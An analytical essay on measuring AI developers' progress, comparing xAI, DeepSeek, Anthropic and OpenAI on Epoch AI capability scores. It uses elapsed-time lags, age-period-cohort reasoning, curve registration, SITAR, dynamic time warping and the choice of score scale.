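Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, tried Grok 3 for about two hours when xAI presented it on 17 February 2025, and placed it close to OpenAI's strongest models. He was impressed that the team had "started from scratch ~1 year ago", a timescale he called unprecedented (quoted in Willison 2025, *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*).

Counting back one year from Grok 3's release in February 2025 gives a start in February 2024, three months after xAI released Grok-1. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* counts about 19 months from xAI's incorporation, but that fits the company's public announcement in July 2023 better than its legal formation. The state register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), dates X.AI Corp.'s incorporation to 9 March 2023, 23 months before Grok 3. Depending on the start date, xAI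 was 12, 19 or 23 months old when it released Grok 3.

xAI's timescale may not have been unprecedented, because DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four weeks before Grok 3 and 18 months after its own founding. Karpathy rated Grok 3 slightly above R1. The ECI gives Grok 3 138.7 points and R1 139.3, though it has no separate score for the "thinking" mode that Karpathy used. Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, noticed the parallel at the time. He said in *The AI Arms Race* (Seitz, 2025) that xAI had become competitive very quickly from a standing start, then added, "But so has DeepSeek." He thought xAI had done the harder job because R1 was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, but DeepSeek had also built that model within the same 18 months.

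Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has used the company's age to explain why it trails. On 17 April 2026 he wrote that xAI was "half the age or less" of its competitors and had a lot of catching up to do, according to BASENOR's *Elon Musk* (2026), a post on a Tesla accessory shop's blog. The American Bazaar (2026) quotes him as saying in May that xAI was half the age of Anthropic and a quarter the age of OpenAI.

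The arithmetic is roughly right. On the day of the May post, xAI was 60% as old as Anthropic and 31% as old as OpenAI counting from xAI's Nevada filing, or 54% and 27% counting from its announcement. But DeepSeek is four months younger than xAI by the filing date and the same age by the announcement date, so youth can't explain a gap between those two.

Comparing scores at the same age makes xAI look very strong. Anthropic was 37 months old when it released Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.6 points. xAI reached that age in April 2026, nine months after it released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 points. xAI was therefore more than 20 points ahead of Anthropic at the same age, even though it was behind the frontier that month. Whether this counts in xAI's favour depends on whether a company's age drives its scores.

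### How long each developer took to match GPT-4

A fixed target makes these comparisons more precise. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 125.8 points on the index. The table shows how many months each developer took to reach that level from three of the starting points described earlier, based on Epoch AI's scores and dates. Scores within 1 point count as equal.

| Developer | Model that matched GPT-4 | Months from founding | Months from first public model | Months from first scored model |
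|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 itself, 125.8 (14 March 2023) | 87 | 57 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 126.6 (29 February 2024) | 37 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2, 125.5 (7 May 2024) | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok-2, 130.4 (12 December 2024) | 21 | 13 | 0 |

The order changes with the starting point. DeepSeek comes first when counted from founding or from first public model, and second from first scored model. xAI comes second from founding, third from first public model and first from first scored model. OpenAI is last in all three, but its position also depends on which model counts as its first public one. Its 57 months run from the first GPT in 2018. Counted from ChatGPT in November 2022, the wait would be under four months, the shortest of any developer from first public model.

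The finishing date also matters. DeepSeek's 10 months depend on the tie rule. Without it, the first scored DeepSeek model to reach GPT-4's level is V3, in December 2024, and the wait becomes 17 months. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, announced the laboratory in April 2023, three months before making it a separate company, so counting from the announcement adds three months. xAI's 21 months shrink to 17 if we use Grok-2's first release in August 2024 instead of the December version that testers scored, and to 13 if we also start from the July 2023 announcement. DeepSeek's wait is therefore between 10 and 20 months, and xAI's between 13 and 21. These choices are enough to reverse the order in the founding column, where DeepSeek appears to build up twice as fast as xAI.

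The result also depends on which version of GPT-4 is the target. OpenAI's June 2023 version has only 121.7 points. If we had used that version, Anthropic would have tied with it in August 2023 through a small model, Claude Instant, and taken about 30 months instead of 37.

### When testing sets the starting point

In March 2020, newspapers used this kind of chart for COVID-19, plotting each country's confirmed cases by the number of days since its 100th case. By calendar date, Britain's outbreak looked much smaller than Italy's. Starting both lines at the 100th case showed that Britain was on a similar path, about two weeks behind.

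Elapsed time was a sensible choice for comparing outbreaks because most new infections come from earlier infections nearby, so an outbreak's size depends heavily on how long it has been running. The weakness was the threshold, since the date a country confirmed its 100th case depended on how much it tested, and nobody knew the date of its 100th infection.

Suppose infections double every three days in two countries, but one country detects a fifth of its infections and the other a twentieth. The first confirms its 100th case when it has 500 infections, and the second when it has 2,000. On a chart that counts days from each country's 100th confirmed case, the two lines coincide, although on day zero the second country has four times as many infections and is six days further into its outbreak. If that country then expands its testing over 12 days until it also detects a fifth of infections,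 its confirmed cases will double every two days, and its outbreak will appear to speed up when only the testing has changed. Several chart makers later switched to deaths, often counting from the tenth, because officials were less likely to miss a death than an infection.

The last column of the GPT-4 table has the same flaw. It shows zero months for xAI only because the company's earlier models have no index scores. Zou reports other results for some of them in *xAI*. Grok-1 scored 23.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Grok-1.5 scored 50.6% four months later. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Grok-1.5 scored 81.3%, compared with about 86% for GPT-4. If Grok-1 had an index score, xAI's wait would be 13 months, and the company would drop from first place to third.

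AI records also allow the equivalent of counting from the 100th case, which is to start the clock when a developer reaches a certain score. Here each developer's clock starts when it matched GPT-4 and stops at its first model with at least 140 points:

| Developer | Matched GPT-4 | First model with 140 points or more | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | o1 (December 2024) | 21 |
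| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 12 |
| DeepSeek | May 2024 | R1, updated version (May 2025) | 13 |
| xAI | December 2024 | Grok 3 mini (April 2025) | 4 |

xAI looks three times as fast as anyone else, partly because its first scored model was already almost 5 points above the threshold, like a country that confirms its first cases late. But the dates are more striking than the waits. These four companies reached GPT-4's level over a period of 21 months, and then they all reached 140 points within five and a half months of one another. Whatever brought them there seems to have arrived for all of them at about the same time.

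### Why the younger company usually wins

In the founding column of the GPT-4 table, the times run suspiciously in order of company age. OpenAI, the oldest, took the longest, followed by Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The founding dates span 91 months, but the dates on which the companies matched GPT-4 span only 21, so the time between the two mostly reflects when each company was founded.

This can be stated exactly. Suppose a follower started d months after the leader and has a lag of L months. The leader had the follower's present score L months ago, when the leader's age was:

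follower's present age + d − L

If the follower's lag, L, is shorter than the difference in age, d, the leader was older when it reached the follower's current score than the follower is now. The follower is therefore ahead when the two are compared by elapsed time.

By this rule, xAI's wait was 66 months shorter than OpenAI's, because xAI was founded 87 months later and matched GPT-4 with a 21-month lag. xAI would beat OpenAI on this measure even if it were seven years behind. It also beats Anthropic, which is 25 months older, as long as its lag is less than about two years. xAI's largest lag behind the frontier's trend in the data to February 2026 was 11.5 months. A new company can therefore easily beat older rivals on elapsed time, so doing so is little evidence of how good the company is.

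### Age, date and starting year

Statistics cannot separate the straight-line effect of a developer's age from that of the calendar, however much data there is. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. They meet it when they try to tell whether people's health or opinions differ because of their age, the year of the survey (the period) or their birth year (the cohort). For AI developers, the cohort is the starting year.

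Suppose a score depends on all three in straight lines:

score = k + α × age + β × date + γ × starting year

Here k is a constant, α is the number of points gained per year of the developer's age, β is the number gained per calendar year, and γ is the advantage or disadvantage of starting a year later. Since age is date minus starting year, age − date + starting year is always zero. We can multiply that zero by any number t and add it to the formula without changing a single score:

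score = k + (α + t) × age + (β − t) × date + (γ + t) × starting year

Every value of t gives a different account of why scores rise, and all of them fit equally well. Here are three imaginary developers with perfectly regular records:

| Start of year | A, founded 2016 | B, founded 2021 | C, founded 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 100 | 96 |
| 2024 | 135 | 115 | 111 |
| 2025 | 150 | 130 | 126 |

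One explanation is that progress is shared. New methods and chips lift every developer by 15 points a year, experience counts for nothing, and each year's delay in starting costs a developer 4 points:

score = 120 + 15 × (date − 2023) − 4 × (starting year − 2016)

Another is that each developer progresses through its own experience. A year of experience is worth 15 points, the calendar adds nothing, and each later starting year is worth 11 points more:

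score = 15 + 15 × age + 11 × (starting year − 2016)

Both formulas give B 130 points in 2025 (120 + 30 − 20 in the first, 15 + 60 + 55 in the second), and both reproduce the other eight scores. But under the first formula the late starters are at a disadvantage, while under the second they are better developers who have had less time. Musk's argument about age relies on the second interpretation.

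More data of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between the two formulas, because their predictions differ only if circumstances change. For a company founded in 2026, both predict 140 points in 2027. If the leading companies stopped publishing and everyone lost access to better chips, the shared account predicts that progress would stop, while the other predicts that it would continue as before.

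Outside evidence is a better way to separate the three effects than assuming that one of them is zero, because that assumption determines the answer. If neither age nor the passing of time makes a developer worse, t must lie between 0 and 15, and the effect of a later start is between −4 and +11 points. If other research also established that at least 12 of the 15 points a year come from shared progress, t would be at most 3, the effect of a later start would be between −4 and −1 points, and late starters would be at a disadvantage.

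Bends in the curves also help, because the problem affects only straight-line trends. If developers of very different ages all change pace around the same date, the cause is probably tied to that date rather than to their ages. Reasoning models are the clearest case. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, when it was almost nine years old. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 at 18 months, and xAI and Anthropic in February, at 23 months and four years. If each company had got there through its own experience, we would expect the releases to be years apart.

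### What the calendar carries

The start date matters because it determines what a new company can use on its first day. OpenAI's 87 months begin in December 2015, a year and a half before Google's researchers described the transformer in 2017, the network design behind all the language models compared here. DeepSeek's first general language model, released in November 2023, used the architecture that Meta had published for its Llama models nine months earlier.

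As methods improve, reaching a given score takes less computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V2 matched its score 14 months later with 1.0 × 10²⁴, about a twentieth as many. Some of that reduction came from DeepSeek's own work, since V2 introduced a more efficient way for the model to refer back to earlier text. But much of it came from work that others had already published, which is one of several reasons why matching an earlier result takes less computation than reaching it first.

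Chips also improve over time, and xAI benefited more from that. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4. xAI then built Colossus, a computing cluster in Memphis, which according to Zou had about 200,000 processors when xAI trained Grok 4. No company could have bought such chips in 2015. DeepSeek had a different head start, because High-Flyer had reportedly bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before DeepSeek existed as a company.

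Staff experience is harder to put on a chart. Fortune (2023) reported that most of xAI's 12 early staff, a count that includes Musk, had worked at Google or its DeepMind laboratory. Zou names Igor Babuschkin, who came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and Greg Yang, from Microsoft Research, among the early technical leaders. xAI started from scratch more with its software and computers than with its researchers, who had learned their trade at other companies' expense. If we counted from when those researchers began working on large models, xAI's start would move back by years.

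Models that anyone can download give newcomers a further advantage. Two weeks before xAI's registration, Meta released LLaMA-65B to researchers. It scores 108.8 on the index, above the 104.6 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI released six years after its founding. A new team in 2023 could study a model of that quality and test its tools on it before training one of its own.

Counting every developer from its own start equates one company's first year in 2016 with another's first year in 2023, and so attributes the whole difference in their results to the companies.

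### Comparisons that still work

Elapsed time still answers questions about a particular period, and it can help a government estimate how soon a new competitor could appear. In the table, companies that started in 2023 with money, chips and experienced staff took between 10 and 21 months to match the best model of March 2023. The table leaves out companies that never matched it, and a company starting in 2026 would have different methods and chips and would need to match much more capable models.

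Developers that started at about the same time, such as xAI and DeepSeek, make the fairest comparison because they faced nearly the same outside conditions at the same ages. Depending on the choices described above, either could rank first by time taken to match GPT-4. DeepSeek reached R1's 139.3 points at 18 months, and xAI reached Grok 3's 138.7 at 19 or 23. By 28 months xAI was ahead, with Grok 4's 147.4 points against 144.7 for DeepSeek's best scored model, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two companies progressed at broadly similar speeds, with perhaps a late advantage for xAI.

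They did so with very different resources. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much computation to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used to train R1.

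## Can records that move at different speeds be stretched to match?

Counting time from each developer's own start can't line up two records that rise at different rates. Curve registration, a family of statistical methods, can stretch or squeeze time as well as shift it. Statisticians use it on curves that share a shape but differ in timing, such as children's heights as they grow.

*Curve Registration* (Ramsay and Li, 1998) illustrates the problem with the growth curves of ten boys. Each boy's growth speeds up sharply at puberty and then slows, but the age at which this happens varies. Averaging the ten curves age by age produces a growth spurt that is longer and weaker than any real boy's. Two boys can differ vertically, because one has the stronger spurt, or horizontally, because one has it earlier. Registration estimates the horizontal difference as a warping function, w(t), which converts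 one curve's time into the other's. The function can stretch or compress time, but it must always increase, so that events stay in order.

If AI developers all followed the same path at their own pace, registration would recover how late each one was and how fast it was moving.

### Lining up a shared event

Landmark registration adjusts the timeline of each record so that an event common to all of them falls at the same point. For language model developers, an obvious landmark is the first reasoning model. The table uses Epoch AI's ECI scores as of September 2026.

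| Developer | First reasoning model | Gain over its previous best | Best score on 12 September 2025 | Best score 12 months after its first reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 7.6 points | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 6.6 points | 142.0 | 146.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 1.0 point | 145.8 | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 7.5 points | 144.4 | 155.0 |

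OpenAI leads and Anthropic is third when developers are compared on the same calendar date, and the two swap places when their landmarks are aligned. But Anthropic's 12 months ended 5.4 months after OpenAI's, and at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, that extra time would add about 6 points, more than Anthropic's 5-point lead. Like comparing by elapsed time, aligning landmarks favours late starters because their records run to later dates, when the frontier is higher.

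With one landmark, we can only shift a record in time. To stretch it, we need a second, such as the first model to match GPT-5's 150 points. OpenAI took 329 days to get there from its first reasoning model. Anthropic took 273 days if Claude Opus 4.5, with 149.97 points, counts as a tie, and 346 days if it doesn't. Anthropic's record therefore runs either 21% faster than OpenAI's or 5% slower, depending on how we treat a gap of 0.03 points. Anthropic also had only 8 points to gain, against OpenAI's 13, because its first reasoning model was stronger.

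Ramsay and Li warn that landmarks can be missing from some curves and hard to date in others. Google DeepMind's first reasoning model barely improved on its predecessor, and the company's big jump came ten weeks later with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its delay behind OpenAI is 4.3 months if the landmark is the first reasoning model and 6.6 months if it is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's landmark is even less clear. For simplicity, Epoch AI labels every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which answers without a long written reasoning stage.

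### Size, timing and speed

Researchers who study child growth have a method that needs no landmarks. Cole, Donaldson and Ben-Shlomo (2010), in *SITAR*, fit one average curve to all the children and adjust it to each child with three numbers:

y = α + h((t − β) × e^γ)

Here y is a child's height at age t, and h is the average curve. The size term, α, moves the curve up or down. The timing term, β, moves it left or right, and is positive for a child who develops late. The speed term, γ, stretches or squeezes the age scale. When γ is 0, e^γ is 1 and the child moves along the curve at the average pace. When γ is 0.41, the child moves along it 1.5 times as fast.

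Cole and colleagues tested the method on 3,245 boys from an English boarding school, with a median of 42 height measurements each. The heights were typically 6.6 cm away from the average curve. Adjusting for size cut this to 2.3 cm, adding timing cut it to 1.2 cm, and adding speed to 0.8 cm. So three numbers per boy accounted for almost all the differences in how they grew.

They also analysed a trial in which girls with Turner syndrome, a genetic condition that causes short stature, took either the drug oxandrolone or a placebo. The drug raised the speed term by 23%, with a small effect on size and no clear effect on timing. Splitting AI developers' records the same way, if possible, would show whether a follower was late, weak or slow, which a lag or a score gap alone can't show.

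### Why a straight line hides a delay

The split only works if the shared curve bends. Suppose h is a straight line, h(s) = a + b × s. Putting this into the SITAR formula and collecting the terms gives:

y = (α + a − b × e^γ × β) + (b × e^γ) × t

We can measure only two properties of a straight line, its slope and its height. The slope gives the developer's speed, but the height depends on both size and timing. Adding d to β makes the developer d years later, and adding b × e^γ × d to α cancels that change exactly. Cole and colleagues point out that size and timing would be indistinguishable in this case.

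In the imaginary pair from earlier, the leader has 100 points in 2020 and gains 10 a year, while the follower has 90 in 2022 and gains 15. If the leader's record is the shared line, the follower's clock runs 1.5 times as fast. We could describe the follower as two years late and 10 points weaker than the shared line, or as four years late and 20 points stronger. Both descriptions give 120 points in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and more scores on the follower's line would not help us choose between them.

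A bend in the shared curve removes the ambiguity. In the next example, a leader's rate of progress rises from 6 to 14 points a year in September 2024. Follower A makes the same progress a year later. Follower B speeds up on the same date as the leader but always stays 14 points behind.

| September | Leader | Follower A (one year late) | Follower B (14 points weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126 | 120 | 112 |
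| 2024 | 132 | 126 | 118 |
| 2025 | 146 | 132 | 132 |
| 2026 | 160 | 146 | 146 |

The two followers have identical scores from September 2025 onward, so only the earlier data distinguish A, which was late, from B, which was weak. A true delay therefore can't be identified for a developer whose record begins after the bend. Moonshot's ECI record begins in July 2025, ten months after the first reasoning models. xAI has only one scored model from before it adopted reasoning, Grok-2, and one model isn't enough to establish its earlier rate.

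Economists face the same problem in studying why technologies spread unevenly. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it afterwards. They fit one common curve for each technology, shifted sideways for late arrival and up or down for intensity of use. The earlier method of measuring lags combines the two. If a country gets telephones ten years late and then installs few of them, it may reach the American level of use 30 years after the United States did, and the earlier method would record a 30-year lag.

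Comin and Mestieri can separate late arrival from low use because use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then levels off. In their formula, part of the growth in use follows the logarithm of the time since arrival. The slope of a logarithm is 1 divided by that time, so it is ten times as steep after five years as after 50. If growth is slowing quickly, the technology must have arrived recently. They note that the data must include some of this curved stretch, because late arrival and low use look the same once the curve has straightened.

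Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average arrival lag was 42 years, and people in non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as people in Western ones. Over two centuries, arrival lags converged while differences in use widened, so a single lag figure would have mixed up two opposite trends.

We can try the same split on reasoning models. DeepSeek released its first one 4.3 months after OpenAI did. In the 12 months after each developer's first release, DeepSeek gained 6.8 points and OpenAI gained 13.4. This suggests DeepSeek was only slightly late but gained much less from the new method. However, the estimate depends heavily on when we make it. At 18 months after each developer's first reasoning model, DeepSeek was 9.3 points below OpenAI. At 19 months it was 3.4 points below, because it had released better models.

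### A perfect match is always possible

SITAR allows each developer one shift and one change of speed. A more flexible warp can vary the speed along the record, so it can match any two rising records exactly.

To see why, let L(t) be the leader's score and F(t) the follower's, and suppose that both always rise and cover the same range of scores. On any date t the follower has some score F(t), and the leader passed that score on exactly one date. Call that date w(t), so that:

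L(w(t)) = F(t)

F(t) rises with t, and the leader reached higher scores later, so w(t) increases too. This makes w a valid warping function, and applying it makes the two curves coincide everywhere. We assumed nothing about how the developers made their progress, so a perfect match is not evidence that they followed the same path.

The follower's lag is t − w(t), so the warp contains the same information as the lag. The slope of w is the follower's current rate divided by the leader's rate when the leader had the same score. For the follower that gains 15 points a year against a leader's 10, the warp is w(t) = 2019 + 1.5 × (t − 2022). At the start of 2024, w(t) is 2022, so the lag is two years, as before. A chart of the aligned records would show one line, and the follower's 50% faster rate would appear only as the 1.5 in the warp, so publishing the chart without the warp hides the difference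 in speed.

The method is safer to use on growth curves. A chart of how quickly boys' growth speeds up and slows down has peaks and troughs. A warp can move a peak to another age but can't change its height, so any mismatch left after warping is informative. A developer's best score so far never falls, so its record has no peaks to check. Ramsay and Li suggest studying the warps as well as the aligned curves. *A functional mixed-effects model for the joint analysis of amplitude and phase* (2026) analyses both in a single model for growing larvae.

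For DeepSeek and OpenAI, how much the records must be stretched is more interesting than how well they then match. The table dates each DeepSeek model by the first OpenAI model that scored higher. The last column shows how many days of OpenAI's past progress DeepSeek covered per calendar day since the model in the row above.

| DeepSeek model | ECI score | First OpenAI model with a higher score | Lag | OpenAI days per DeepSeek day |
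|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (20 January 2025) | 139.7 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1.1 months | |
| V3.2 (1 December 2025) | 146.5 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 7.5 months | 0.38 |
| V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | 149.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 8.5 months | 0.78 |
| V4 Pro, updated (13 August 2026) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 6.2 months | 1.64 |

DeepSeek was falling further behind when the value was below 1 and gaining when it was above 1. It lost ground through 2025 and early 2026, then recovered some of it in the summer. If we registered the two records and looked only at the result, the two companies would appear to be on the same path.

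### Letting an algorithm find the stretch

Dynamic time warping finds a warp automatically. Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, wanted a computer to recognize a word whether the speaker said it quickly or slowly. Their algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Put the readings from one recording along the side of a grid and those from the other along the top. In each cell, write how different the two readings are.
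2. Consider paths through the grid that start by pairing the two first readings and end by pairing the two last ones. A path can never go backwards or skip a reading.
3. Find the path with the smallest total difference. The computer doesn't have to try every path, because the best route to any cell must pass through one of its neighbours by that neighbour's own best route.

The rule that the last readings must be paired suits two recordings of the same word, but we would have to drop it to compare a leading developer with a follower. Suppose a leader scores 100, 110, 120 and 130 points at half-yearly intervals, and a follower scores 90, 100, 110 and 120 on the same dates, repeating the leader's progress half a year later. Comparing the records date by date gives a total difference of 40 points. The best path reduces this to 20 by correctly pairing the follower's last three scores with the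 leader's equal scores from half a year earlier. But the path must end by also pairing the follower's 120 with the leader's 130, as if the follower had caught up.

Sakoe and Chiba also found that a warp can be too flexible. If the algorithm can stretch any sound to any length, different words start to look alike, and their test list included confusable pairs of Japanese place names such as Fukushima and Tokushima. The best results came from limiting the path's slope, which in effect kept either recording from running at more than twice the pace of the other. The same limit would rule out DeepSeek's 0.38 for most of 2025, but there is no reason to think a limit tuned on speech applies to companies.

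For speech, researchers could find the right limit by experiment, because they knew which word each person had said and could count the mistakes, but nobody knows the true alignment of two AI developers' records. *Follow the Leader* (2025) uses dynamic time warping to work out which of two financial markets moves first. Its task is somewhat easier, because market returns have ups and downs to match.

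### Too few releases

The boys in the SITAR study had a median of 42 measurements each. xAI has nine models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and only seven of them raised its best score. The study also used thousands of boys to estimate the shared curve, but there are few AI developers.

SITAR deals with sparse records by pulling them towards the average. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Infant Growth*, a study of twins' weights, explains that the curves of children with fewer measurements are "shrunk" in this way. This is sensible for infants, but a new AI company with two scored models would look average mainly because it had so few scores. In *Using Super-Imposition by Translation And Rotation (SITAR) to relate pubertal growth*, Cole, Kuh and colleagues (2016) supported their analysis of people measured infrequently by adding a second group measured more often. The nearest equivalent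 for AI would be to borrow the frontier's curve, but the frontier consists of the leading developers' own scores, so a leader would partly be compared with itself.

More flexible warps need even more data. Ramsay and Li give an example in which one curve is twice as tall as the other and no change of timing is needed. A warp with 21 adjustable points still squeezed some stretches of time and expanded others to reduce the difference in height. Using 11 points, or a much heavier penalty on bending, mostly fixed the problem. In an AI record, the same error would make a developer's lower scores look like a delay. Ramsay and Li advise keeping the warp as simple as the data allow, but they found no automatic way to decide how simple that is.

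The scores also contain error. DeepSeek V4 Pro's uncertainty range is 147.5 to 151.2 points. Depending on where in that range its true score lies, the OpenAI model that first beat it could have been released any time between June and December 2025. That span somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because errors in the index tend to shift models' scores in the same direction. Even so, a warp that passes exactly through every release will turn a lot of noise into apparent changes of speed.

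We can check a warp by seeing whether it predicts the next release. A straight warp from R1 to V4 Pro, fitted in April 2026, would have had DeepSeek covering 0.51 OpenAI days per day and reaching about 150.0 points in August 2026. A warp that bends at each release in the table would have continued at 0.78 and given 150.3. DeepSeek reached 155.2, so both predictions were about 5 points too low, and the extra bends hardly helped.

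Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no paper that applies curve registration, SITAR or dynamic time warping to the records of AI developers. The closest work, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), sorted 1,079 histories of record benchmark scores by shape and found three groups: steady growth, early levelling off, and a long flat stretch followed by a burst. To find the clearest examples of each shape, it gave the histories a common length and a scale from 0 to 1, then compared them point by point. This works for comparing shapes, but it makes a benchmark that levelled off in one year look the same as one that took five.

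*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) comes closer to registration. It fits a single curve for how AI models' success falls as tasks get longer, and the curve shifts steadily with the models' release dates. The shift is the same for every developer, so it measures the pace of the whole field. The paper also let the curve's slope change over time and found no significant change.

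## Does the choice of scale decide who is improving faster?

Registration stretches the time axis of a chart. We can also stretch the score axis, because capability has no agreed unit. METR's time horizons, for example, rise more and more steeply when plotted in hours, but not when plotted in doublings. Some comparisons between developers give the same result on every such scale, while others can reverse.

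### What a change of scale leaves alone

We rescale a record by replacing every score x with g(x), where g is a strictly increasing function such as the logarithm, so the order of the scores doesn't change. Let L(t) be the leader's best score at time t and F(t) the follower's.

The order of two scores survives by the definition of g. The lag survives too. It runs from the last date s on which

L(s) ≤ F(t)

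and because g is strictly increasing, this holds exactly when g(L(s)) ≤ g(F(t)). The same dates pass the test before and after rescaling, so the lag doesn't change.

Score gaps do change, because g(L) − g(F) is generally different from L − F. Rates also change, by the chain rule of calculus:

follower's new rate = g′(F) × follower's old rate

Here g′(F) is the steepness of g at the follower's score. The leader's rate is multiplied by g′(L) instead. Since the two developers have different scores, these multipliers can differ enough to reverse which rate is higher. For acceleration there is an extra term:

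new acceleration = g′(F) × old acceleration + g″(F) × (old rate)²

Even if the old acceleration is zero, the last term can make steady progress look as if it is speeding up or slowing down.

Here are the time horizons, in minutes, of two imaginary developers:

| January | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | none |
| 2024 | 40 | none |
| 2025 | 100 | 10 |
| 2026 | 160 | 40 |

During 2025 the leader gained 60 minutes and the follower 30, so on a linear scale the leader improved twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale the follower improved almost three times as fast, because its horizon doubled twice while the leader's grew by a factor of 1.6, or about 0.7 doublings. The gap widened from 90 minutes to 120 when measured as a difference, but narrowed from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4 when measured as a ratio. The follower stayed two years behind throughout, and each developer took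 one year to get from 10 minutes to 40. These two comparisons don't depend on the scale because they only involve dates.

Real records can reverse in the same way. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Meta's best model rose from 133.1 to 155.1 points between 8 April 2025 and 8 April 2026, a gain of 22 points, while OpenAI's rose from 142.8 to 157.7, a gain of 15. The scores can be converted to task length at about 5 points per doubling, the rate that held when Epoch AI launched the index. If OpenAI's final task length is set to 100, OpenAI rose from 12.7 to 100 and Meta from 3.3 to 69.5, so OpenAI gained about a third more. The conversion is rough because the rate may not be constant.

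A follower that is still behind at the end of a period can't have improved faster on every scale. The leader always crossed some range of scores during the period that the follower didn't, and a scale that stretches this range enough gives the leader the larger gain. A follower that overtakes the leader has gained more on every scale, because it crossed all the scores the leader did and more. A claim that a follower is improving faster while still behind therefore depends on the choice of scale, unless the claim is about a shrinking time lag.

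### How a tie rule brings the scale back

Epoch AI treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal, which makes the lag depend on the scale again. At 5 points per doubling, 1 point is about a 15% difference in time horizon. That is 45 seconds for a model with a five-minute horizon, but an hour and a half for one with a ten-hour horizon. If Epoch AI had instead treated time horizons within half an hour of each other as equal, GPT-4 would have tied with models whose horizons were many times shorter, and the early lags would have been much shorter.

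The paired bootstrap that Epoch AI later used for open-weight models avoids this problem. It only counts which model scored higher in each round, so rescaling the finished scores doesn't change the result. A lag read off a trend line does depend on the scale, because a frontier that rises in a straight line on one scale is curved on another.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

The choice of scale matters largely because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no scale is clearly the right one. To say that one developer improved twice as much as another, we need equal steps on the scale to represent equal amounts of capability, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Benchmarks support only weaker claims about which model is better. If one model beats another on a good mathematics test, it is probably better at mathematics, but a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't make it 50% better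 than a model that scored 4.

The ECI looks as if it solves this, since equal steps on it are meant to be equal improvements. But the size of each step comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes when it converts scores to capabilities. Suppose that in the same year developer A goes from 27% to 50% on a benchmark and developer B from 73% to 88%. Here are their gains, in arbitrary units, under the standard curve and two less symmetrical ones:

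| Assumed curve | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the standard one | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| e^(−e^(−x)), which nears 100% slowly | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 − e^(−e^x), which nears 100% quickly | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The developers improve equally fast under the first curve, but B improves about 40% faster under the second and about 40% slower under the third. Lewis says that other curves can fit benchmark data as well as the standard one. He considers this a minor problem because switching curves would change the size of individual steps but not the broad shape of the record.

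Lewis is more worried that people design benchmarks around the models they expect to test. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, slowing progress could still look steady. The index can distinguish slowing progress from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. He suspects that the 2024 speed-up, which appears in both the ECI and the time horizon, could be an artefact of both measures.

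Comparing developers partly tests this suspicion, because rescaling changes scores but not dates. The leader in the last section went from 126 to 132 to 146 to 160, and the follower was always 14 points behind. If we count every point below 132 as 2.33 points, the leader's speed-up disappears, but the follower's yearly gains become 14, 33 and 14, so it still speeds up. If developers at very different levels accelerate on the same date, the scale can't be the only cause. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic had similar scores, roughly 129 to 134, just before their first reasoning models, so their records are a weak test.

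The choice of scale affects current claims about acceleration. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That figure compares Anthropic's gains at high ECI scores with its gains at lower ones, so it depends on the ECI's scale. If points above 150 counted for half as much, much of the acceleration would disappear. But preferring such a scale would require an independent reason, beyond wanting the trend to be a straight line.

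### The case for measuring in hours

The best reply to Lewis is that some scales have meaning outside the test. Hours of a skilled person's work are one such scale, and zero hours is a real zero. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, calls time horizons "the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive."

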